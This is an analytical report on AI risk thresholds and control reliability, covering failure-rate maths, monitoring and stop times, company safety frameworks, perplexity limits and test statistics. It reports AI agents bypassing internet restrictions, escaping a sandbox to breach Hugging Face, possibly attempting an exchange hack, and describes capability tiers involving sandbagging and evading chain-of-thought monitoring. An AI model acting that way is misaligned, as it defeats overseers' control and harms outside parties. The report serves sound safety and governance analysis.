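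How strict a risk limit is depends on which harms it covers. Koessler and colleagues describe how US rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers: debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which kept the total permitted risk about the same. Applying the new limit to each danger separately would have roughly tripled that total.

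A threshold also needs a defined area and time period in which harm counts. The US nuclear goals cover individuals within one mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles. For AI, Koessler and colleagues think the area may have to be the whole world, because companies offer their services everywhere. A 12-month period would suit a company's yearly planning but would leave out harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

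Criminals carry out cyberattacks without AI too, so a threshold for cyberattacks should usually limit the increase that a model causes. Koessler and colleagues want companies to express that increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. Deciding what to compare the model with is harder. If a company assumes that its rivals will release equally dangerous models anyway, its own contribution looks small, and every rival can reason the same way. An AI system that escapes control is a new risk rather than an addition to an old one, so the limit should cover the whole risk.

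An incident at OpenAI in September 2026 illustrates why the conditions and the consequence matter. The company's safety case (its argument that a training run was acceptably safe) assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. On September 20, an agent reached a public chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the run was supposed to stop automatically but kept going, and that people were then unsure whether to stop it. A company can avoid that confusion by deciding beforehand who will stop which activities, and when.

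OpenAI was clearer about when it would restart. It paused training of its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. Crossing a limit doesn't always have to lead to a halt, though. Koessler and colleagues suggest milder consequences, such as notifying the board or a regulator, or having outsiders run another round of tests.

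### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The probability is the hardest part to specify, and many AI thresholds leave it out. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, such as the 10^25 operations above which the EU's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk. Developers can easily measure training compute and can forecast it before training begins, but it is only loosely related to harm.

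A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A model's abilities affect how much harm it could cause, but the harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold limits the harm directly, for example by allowing at most a 1 in 100,000 chance per year that the model leads to an outbreak killing 1,000 people.

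Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute, capability and risk thresholds for different purposes. Regulators can use compute to pick out models that deserve a closer look. Companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds to decide whether a model needs more safeguards, and should use risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. To do this, a company first chooses an acceptable level of risk. It then builds a risk model, which maps the routes from a model's abilities to the harm they could cause, and looks for the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. Early risk models would probably cover only a few important routes, because mapping every route is extremely difficult for a technology with so many uses.

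Companies can set capability thresholds without a risk limit, and in 2024 they mostly did. Koessler and colleagues found that companies asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm but seldom how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make a threshold too strict, because other barriers may prevent the harm. It can also make thresholds inconsistent. If a company's cyber threshold allows a risk of 1 in 1,000 and its biological threshold allows 1 in a million for equally severe harm, the company is probably spending its safety budget badly. It would notice only if it measured both risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths. A risk limit also leaves developers free to invent better safeguards, whereas a regulator who requires specific safeguards may lock in poor choices.

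The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection, so they want risk thresholds to inform decisions, not determine them.

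Another objection is that AI models are like electricity, whose producers aren't responsible for everything customers do with it. Koessler and colleagues reply that regulators can specify which effects count. They think the case for a limit is strongest where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no other company further down the supply chain could be held responsible for it. A further objection is that a limit tempts companies to underestimate the risk. They reply that a regulator could require companies to ask different assessors about different steps of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no single assessor determines the total.

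People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that found limits ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion a year for accidents that kill 1,000 people, depending on the industry and country. They argue that companies still decide implicitly how much risk to accept whenever they release a model.

If risk estimates are too unreliable to decide whether a model is safe to release, they are also unreliable for setting the proposal's capability threshold. But a company can set that threshold long before it has a finished model and a launch date, which gives outsiders time to challenge its assumptions. The estimate would be no more accurate, but the company would have less reason to skew it.

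### From a yearly limit to failures per attempt

We can translate a risk limit into a requirement on control by rearranging the earlier equation for the expected number of catastrophes a year. Let L be the yearly limit, A the number of attempts a year and h the chance that an uncontrolled attempt ends in catastrophe. The highest acceptable probability of failure on demand is then

p = L / (A × h)

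Suppose the limit on the risk of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, there are 10,000 dangerous attempts a year, and 1% of uncontrolled attempts end in catastrophe. Without control, there would be about 100 catastrophes a year. Control has to reduce that by a factor of a million, so it can fail in at most one in a million attempts. At that rate, control would fail about once a century and a catastrophe would occur about once every 10,000 years.

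| Change to the example | Control may fail once in |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 million attempts |
| Limit of 1 in 100,000 a year | 10 million attempts |
| Limit of 1 in 1,000 a year | 100,000 attempts |
| 100,000 attempts a year | 10 million attempts |
| 1,000 attempts a year | 100,000 attempts |
| 10% of uncontrolled attempts end in catastrophe | 10 million attempts |
| 0.1% of uncontrolled attempts end in catastrophe | 100,000 attempts |

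A tenfold change in any input changes the answer tenfold. A company that can't improve its safeguards could therefore meet the same limit by reducing the number of attempts, perhaps by giving fewer people access to the model.

The limit is a choice, but the other two inputs are estimates. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the requirement could be anywhere between one failure in 10,000 attempts and one in 100 million. Planning for the middle of that range isn't cautious enough. Suppose the number of attempts a year is equally likely to be 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The average is 37,000, so with the other inputs unchanged, control can fail at most once in 3.7 million attempts, which is nearly four times as strict as the requirement for 10,000 attempts a year.

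The same formula can produce a capability threshold. Suppose a company faces 10,000 attempts a year and its safeguards fail once in 100,000 attempts. It meets the limit as long as no more than 0.1% of uncontrolled attempts would end in catastrophe. A new model capable enough to raise that share to 1% would be over the threshold, and before releasing it the company would need safeguards that fail a tenth as often, or a tenth as many attempts.

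The agents that Li and colleagues tested continued forbidden behaviour in about 60% of high-risk tasks. If control failed that often in dangerous attempts, the limit in the example would allow only one attempt in 60 years. The comparison is rough because the tasks tested add-on safeguards for one agent, rather than every safeguard a careful developer might use. But it suggests that an agent's own willingness to stop can contribute very little towards achieving a failure rate of one in a million.

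If the limit covers the whole field, developers have to share it. Suppose five companies each face 10,000 attempts a year. An equal share of the limit is 1 in 50,000 a year, so control at each company can fail at most once in five million attempts. If the companies instead divide the original 10,000 attempts among themselves, the requirement stays at one failure in a million attempts, because each company's attempts fall along with its share of the limit. The number of companies matters only if it raises the total number of attempts.

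One careless company can push the whole field over its risk limit. Suppose each of the five companies again faces 10,000 attempts. Control fails once in ten million attempts at four of them, but once in 100,000 at the fifth. The fifth company alone adds a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the shared limit, and the other four can't compensate however good their safeguards are. A shared limit therefore needs someone with the authority to assign each company a share and to stop any company that exceeds it.

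### Safety integrity levels

Engineers in other industries have long turned risk limits into reliability requirements. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, covers equipment such as an automatic shutdown that closes a valve when the pressure gets too high. Engineers work out how reliable the shutdown must be by comparing the risk without it to the risk they can tolerate. If a vessel would burst once in ten years without the shutdown, and the tolerable rate is once in 50,000 years, the shutdown may fail at most once in every 5,000 times it is needed.

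The standard groups such requirements into four safety integrity levels, each ten times as strict as the one before. The levels limit how often a safeguard fails on demand if it is needed no more than once a year, and how many dangerous failures it has per hour if it is needed more often or continuously.

| Level | Failures on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
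| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

One failure in a million attempts is a tenth of the lowest on-demand failure probability for level 4. But a safeguard that faces 10,000 attempts a year should be rated on the hourly scale, where the same requirement looks far easier. At that rate of attempts, it allows one failure of control per century, or about one in 880,000 hours, which is only level 1.

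Both figures allow the same number of failures, but they suit different kinds of safeguard. A valve closes every time until it breaks, so one that breaks once a century can handle 10,000 demands a year until then. An AI monitor in perfect working order can still miss an attempt that it doesn't recognise. Each attempt is a new chance to fail, so the developer has to show that the monitor fails no more than once in a million attempts, and a level 1 rating for the hardware would be no evidence of that.

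The figures in the standard also apply to random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out, whose rates engineers can estimate from many similar parts. For mistakes in design and software, the standard mainly requires careful development methods, which become more demanding at higher levels. Most of the dangerous flaws in a trained model are more like design mistakes, because every copy of the model has them from the start rather than developing them through wear.

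Other assumptions fail too. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can't specify the failure modes of frontier AI in advance. An AI agent, unlike the pressure in a vessel, might also wait for a gap in its safeguards. And AI developers would have to repeat the analysis for each more capable model, as a plant's engineers do when they replace a pump with a far more powerful one.

Jackson and colleagues describe an attempt by Wisakanto and others to adapt risk assessment to AI. The method sorts risks into broad bands and makes assessors record their assumptions and uncertainty. Broad bands are sensible when the inputs could be wrong by a factor of ten, but assessors still need evidence of how often a safeguard fails before they can choose the right band.

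AI developers can more easily follow the standard in assigning a level to a complete safety function, from the sensor that detects the pressure to the valve that closes. An excellent sensor does not raise the function's level if the valve is too slow.

### Time to intervene

The complete function for an AI system works only if

detection time + decision time + stopping time < time until the harm is irreversible

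Slow responses limit how reliable control can be. If one dangerous attempt in 1,000 does irreversible harm within ten minutes, and people need 20 minutes to respond, control fails at least once in 1,000 attempts however accurate the monitoring is. For control to fail only once in a million attempts, no more than one attempt in a million can do irreversible harm before people respond. The average response time isn't enough to establish this, because a team that usually responds in 20 minutes but takes three hours one time in 100 gives 1% of attempts three hours to succeed.

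OpenAI published some of its own response times in autumn 2026. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in the September incident, the company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In November, OpenAI announced a system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the model stops producing output within 35 seconds of the system receiving an instruction to stop. These times add up to 18 minutes and 35 seconds.

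That total of 18 minutes and 35 seconds would be misleading as a response time because it combines an incident in September with a system OpenAI announced in November, and it leaves out the time people take to decide. In September, staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, so the whole response took up to two and three-quarter hours. OpenAI hopes to reduce the 35 seconds to zero, but that would shorten the total by only about 3%, and faster detection and decisions could save far more time.

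Raj reports that a monitoring system can also order a stop itself, which would remove the wait for a human decision. But the 35-second figure is the longest delay when the stop works, and it doesn't measure how often the stop fails. The September run was also supposed to stop automatically.

The 35-second figure applies to OpenAI's research systems, not its customer products. The company has other ways to take down a model in those products. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains that the stop ends the model's output while the job's own code keeps running. Actions already under way may therefore continue.

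OpenAI can report detection times only for incidents that it detected. Kahn (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the research firm Transluce AI found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. It isn't clear whether this happened or whether OpenAI detected it. Even if OpenAI missed no incidents, one quick detection is weak evidence of reliable monitoring, because a monitor that misses half of all breaches still has an even chance of catching any particular one.

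OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident with its new monitoring switched on. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face's systems, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI ran the replay itself and published no independent validation. It had also expanded the monitoring in response to this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how quickly the monitoring would detect something unfamiliar.

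OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity. That is fast enough for an attack that takes more than a day, as the one on Hugging Face did, but too slow if an agent can publish a dangerous model's weights in ten minutes or open a valve in one second. People have to approve actions that can cause harm that quickly before the system can take them.

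## The thresholds that developers and governments have set

Most of the thresholds that companies and governments had adopted by late 2026 describe what a model can do or how much harm counts as catastrophic. Whoever applies them must decide what probability of that harm is acceptable, so the thresholds give little guidance on how often control of an AI system may fail.

### The laws in California and the EU

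California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they identify, assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The act covers models that a company uses only internally as well as those it sells. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A provider can show that it complies by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

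OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is meant to satisfy both. It covers "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, figures taken from SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. It has four categories of risk: cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control, which means that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Examples of loss of control are a model evading its developer's controls, or doing something on its own that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

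The definition gives precise figures for severity but describes probability only as "foreseeable and material", which one lawyer could apply to a risk of 1 in 100 and another to a risk of 1 in a million. It also puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as extinction, although a rule like the extended British criterion would set very different limits for the two. Because the figures apply to a single incident, they don't cover a gradual loss of human control.

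According to Stelling and colleagues, SB 53 allows a developer to be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to make vague promises. It would be much easier for a court to establish that a developer broke a promise that its safeguards would miss at most one dangerous attempt in 1,000 than a promise that they would be "appropriate". The incentive may be weak, since $1 million is very little to a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

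Companies can also keep their legal promises separate from their other ones. OpenAI still uses its older Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the legal requirements, and that framework may define catastrophic risk differently. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its own approach to catastrophic risk. He takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Companies can legitimately promise more than the law demands, but a regulator may be unable to enforce the extra promises.

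### OpenAI's tiers for loss of control

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. The second and third refer to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working on a task, which developers monitor for signs of bad intentions.

| Tier | What the model can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completes complex tasks reliably but not at an expert's level; deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Subtly underperforms on a test when told to |
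| 2 | Roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks; can reliably evade many methods of detection, including chain-of-thought monitoring | Inserts hidden flaws into software that survive expert review |
| 3 | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects; monitoring can't reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control | Acquires resources despite active countermeasures |

These are capability thresholds, and whether a model reaches them depends heavily on what "reliably" means. A model that could evade monitoring in one attempt out of 100 presumably wouldn't count as evading it reliably, so it might stay below tier 2. But if control may fail only once in a million dangerous attempts, as in the earlier example, that model would already evade monitoring 10,000 times too often unless other safeguards stopped it.

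Higher tiers are also harder to apply. A developer can check whether a model is at tier 1 by giving it tasks and watching what it does. At tier 3, by definition, watching no longer works well, so a model might reach that tier without appearing to. OpenAI calls all of these tiers exploratory, except those for risks from AI that improves itself.

OpenAI takes two sensible precautions that partly allow for this problem. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats a model's performance in a one-time test as a lower bound on its abilities, because users may later find ways to improve its performance.

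After deciding that a model has reached a tier, a developer still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI says that it estimates the probability and severity of harm from loss of control, and that it won't deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels". Its rules for accepting risk set no maximum probability. Even deciding whether a model has reached a threshold involves "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so two careful people could apply the same rules to the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions.

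The Preparedness Framework is clearer about when safeguards must be in place. Once a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires them during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. This matters for loss of control because an agent can escape before its developer releases it, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

A threshold can halt a project even if it isn't numerical. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks, while it dealt with a possible Critical level of cyber capability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that the company used the pause to strengthen its safeguards and prepare a new version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was therefore rewriting its rules just when they had begun to delay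 its work. It may well have made them stricter, but outsiders can't judge without seeing what changed and why.

### What an assessment of 12 companies found

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the frameworks of 12 developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power, finance and other high-risk industries. For each developer on each criterion, they published a score, the relevant quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

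Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best peer practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Governing risk | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risk | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risk | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risk | 17% | 39% |

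A numerical limit would belong to the last of these areas, where the industry's best practices combined would score only 39%. Companies could improve their governance a good deal by copying one another, but none had set a risk limit good enough to copy. Stelling and colleagues wanted each company to state its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, quantitative or qualitative.

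They also wanted companies to pair each danger signal with a required level of protection. If a model's score on a dangerous task passes a set threshold, the safeguards must meet a set standard, and the company must explain why that standard keeps the risk within its tolerance. If the safeguards can't meet the standard, the company must stop development or deployment. Setting these rules amounts to calculating an acceptable failure rate, so a company must first choose a risk tolerance.

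Protection against loss of control was especially weak. Companies typically described open research directions instead of safeguards. Most also kept discretion over drastic steps such as a pause, using phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who would make the final decision. The median score for having an executive responsible for risk was zero, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

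These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, not how safe they are. A company with excellent unwritten practices would score badly, and one that ignores its own framework could score well. Scoring also involves judgement, and the criteria come largely from an earlier paper whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also co-wrote the assessment. Stelling and colleagues say the low scores may be natural in such a young field, and companies have revised their documents since. The finding about risk tolerance is more robust than the overall percentages, because anyone can check whether a framework states a number.

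### Ratings in words

Without a numerical limit, a company tends to report its conclusions in words. In its 2026 system cards, the safety documents that accompany new models, Anthropic rated risk as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. A reader can tell that the company thought the risk had gone up, but not whether it had doubled or become 100 times as large, or how far it could still rise before Anthropic would hold a model back.

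Words like "low" can be precise if somebody defines them, as British regulators do with "broadly acceptable". Without a definition, one reader may take a "low" risk of catastrophe to mean 1 in 100 and another may take it to mean one in a million, and both may be content. The time period is also missing, so "low" could describe a 1 in 1,000 chance per month or over a model's whole working life.

The evidence behind a rating may be extensive. Mowshowitz, a severe critic of the companies, finds the risk reports of Anthropic and OpenAI enlightening and often alarming, and says they reveal things that are embarrassing for the companies. But outsiders can't show that a limit has been crossed unless the company has said beforehand which result would change the rating. Suppose a company finds its model disabling a monitor in two out of 10,000 test runs. It could reasonably call the risk "low" because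 this is so rare, or stop calling it "low" because it happened at all.

OpenAI's governance framework has a partial remedy. When the company accepts a risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions that could invalidate it. If OpenAI published a condition such as "the model gains internet access", people could check whether it had been met without agreeing on a probability.

### Comparing a model with its rivals

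Companies can also avoid stating how much total risk they accept by considering only marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to a baseline. The baseline may be information already on the internet, older tools, or models that rivals have released.

There is good reason to do this, because a company prevents little harm by withholding a model if a criminal can already get equally good help with a cyberattack from a competitor's. Withholding it may even do some damage, because customers will move to the less careful company. The Decoder reports that the 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could lead them all to weaken their standards.

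That weakening can compound with each release. Suppose each new model may be at most 10% more dangerous than the most dangerous model already on the market. If every release uses the full allowance, the 25th will be nearly 11 times as dangerous as the original baseline, even though no company broke the rule or decided that an elevenfold increase was acceptable.

A fixed baseline would prevent this. If every release were compared with the original model, the second release in the example would be 21% more dangerous and would fail. OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for one of its biological thresholds, which concerns how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Such a threshold stays the same even if the models on the market become more dangerous. But the comparison gets less realistic every year, because a novice in 2026 can choose from many newer tools.

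For loss of control, the case for comparing models with their rivals is much weaker. Criminals can substitute one model for another, but each AI system that might escape control adds its own risk. If one company's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe on its own, and a rival's model independently has the same chance, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1.99%. A developer could still argue that its model is worth the added risk because it would help to defend against the rival's, but then it has to show that the model reduces the total risk, not just that it is no worse than the rival's.

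### Perplexity as a common limit

If companies relax their rules because of one another, the obvious remedy is a shared limit. In November 2026, leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed one.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went first. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, … pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then

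log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Lower values mean better predictions. Pachocki thinks most surprising new abilities come from progress on this kind of prediction. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the levels at which OpenAI has seen abilities appear. The middle column converts each level into the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms.

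| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% to 51% | Unknown, but Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

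Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He gives a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a sufficient advance. He expects current methods of checking alignment to work less well as models improve, and thinks that AI could set off a rapid series of advances in training as soon as 2027.

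This approach does not require estimating the probability of catastrophe. People have some evidence that control works on existing models, and a shared limit would keep new models within the range covered by that evidence until people had evidence that control works in the next range. In effect, this makes the limits of situational control explicit. Perplexity also has an advantage over training compute as a measure, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computation.

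It also has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki acknowledges. Companies use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. David Manheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, so that −ln p summed over the passage is 91 for both. If one model splits the passage into 100 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.91, the same as GPT-4's. If the other splits it into 130, its log-perplexity is 0.70, at the edge of the range that worries Pachocki. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this problem, but the companies would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

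Perplexity also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the progress between them came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed all of that progress. A company that reached the limit today could stop pretraining and keep making the model more capable in other ways, which is presumably why Pachocki wants other measurements too.

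No one knows where the limit should be, either. OpenAI didn't foresee which abilities would appear at which level, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doesn't know what will appear next. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it might take effect. Outsiders would also have trouble enforcing a limit, because OpenAI's figures come from its internal code and, as Infocom reports, third parties can't verify them.

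### Limits on superintelligence

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned Pachocki's idea into two principles in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people, though the limit could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second would have developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Altman and Brockman say the test at the first threshold should be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

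The first principle is unusual for a company's safety proposal because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman reason that we may be unable to control something vastly beyond our understanding. Their position is close to Yampolskiy's, but he concludes that control will fail, not that capability should stop rising before that happens.

Monitorability is a reasonable place to start, since people can't stop an action in time if they don't know about it. But Altman and Brockman give no figure for how much of a model's dangerous behaviour the monitors must catch. Their first principle requires measuring human intelligence as well as a model's, and perplexity isn't obviously suited to that, because people's ability to guess the next token has little to do with their ability to supervise anything. They accept that interpreting the standards will take some judgement.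 The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called it a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot.

Companies could work out those details through the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six technology companies signed in September. It commits them to developing safety standards, and Altman thinks a discussion of perplexity could help. But the accord relies on self-regulation, and nobody can enforce it in court.

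### Anthropic's proposed law and its delay

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the rules to be mandatory. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, outlines a law that would require frontier companies to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give resident evaluators much the same access as employees. The law would also slow down AI that improves itself and regulate the general pace of progress.

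Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes these rules in more detail. Companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they began training a new frontier model, began using it internally or released it. Regulators could block releases, training runs or internal uses that posed an unacceptable risk. Except for safety work, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. An agency could extend the wait.

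The waiting period is the only limit here that anyone could verify by checking dates. Even if training took no time, the wait would limit self-improvement to four to six generations a year. But waiting makes a dangerous model safer only if someone uses the time to find and fix its problems. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of its own, but for only 14 days.

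To regulate the pace, Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". According to Diario TI, he proposes no values for the thresholds and would leave them to a qualified agency. "Corresponding" could be defined precisely to mean that, for a given number of attempts, the safeguards' failure rate must fall by the same factor as the danger of an uncontrolled attempt rises. An agency could require that without first agreeing on how much total risk is acceptable, although it would still have to measure how often the safeguards fail.

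Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI reports that the delay will continue if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, so Anthropic itself judges whether the work is good enough. Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

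Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but doubts that it would constrain companies. He asks who would decide what a risk assessment must contain and whether it is good enough, and he can't see how to specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. He adds that evaluators at the companies so far haven't received the full access that the companies promised. He is also unsatisfied with Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI can't be built safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find out. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which is another rating in words rather than a number.

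### The case for and against thresholds in words

Defenders of qualitative thresholds can fairly argue that a misleadingly precise number is worse than a verbal description. Suppose a company's limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and its analysts estimate the risk at 1 in 10,000 but could be wrong by a factor of 100 either way. The model passes because the estimate is a tenth of the limit, even though the true risk might be as high as 1 in 100. Readers may trust the estimate more than the analysts do, and the limit gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, as Koessler and colleagues warn. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control are still exploratory, and attaching exact probabilities to them now would suggest knowledge that nobody has.

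But describing the risk in words doesn't remove the uncertainty. The analysts in this example could call the risk "low" and be just as wrong, and readers would know less about how far off the estimate might be. Publishing the full range, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, would show that the company can't yet tell whether it meets its limit. A company can bias a word as easily as a number, and critics would find the bias harder to prove in a word.

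A company that limits itself to "acceptable" risk can also start accepting ten times as much risk without changing the text of its policy. If its limit were a number, it would have to raise it, say from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and everyone could see the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened even their written commitments without a clear justification. Without a log of the changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision is legitimate or a retreat from the commitment.

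A threshold can be testable without specifying a probability. A company could promise not to run a model above a certain capability unless staff have stopped every copy of it within one minute in each of ten unannounced drills, with an outside observer present. This would be a clear improvement on "sufficiently minimized", because the observer could report a failure without estimating the risk of catastrophe, and the company couldn't easily reinterpret the rule afterwards. But a stop mechanism that fails one time in 20 would still have about a 60% chance of passing all ten drills.

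## What testing can show about rare failures

Ten successful stop drills in a row are only weak evidence that a stop mechanism is reliable. A mechanism that fails 26% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing all ten, so testers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 26%. To rule out lower rates, they need a longer run of drills without a failure, and they can calculate the required length in advance.

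### The rule of three

If control fails with probability p in each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the failure rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

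This is the 95% upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate that the results do not rule out at 95% confidence. Statisticians call the formula the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have never had a disaster with an operation and might think the risk is zero. The paper gives the rule for more than 30 cases. At exactly 30, the rule gives 10% and the full calculation gives 9.5%.

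| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion |

To show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, the limit aviation regulators use, testers need three billion hours of operation without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

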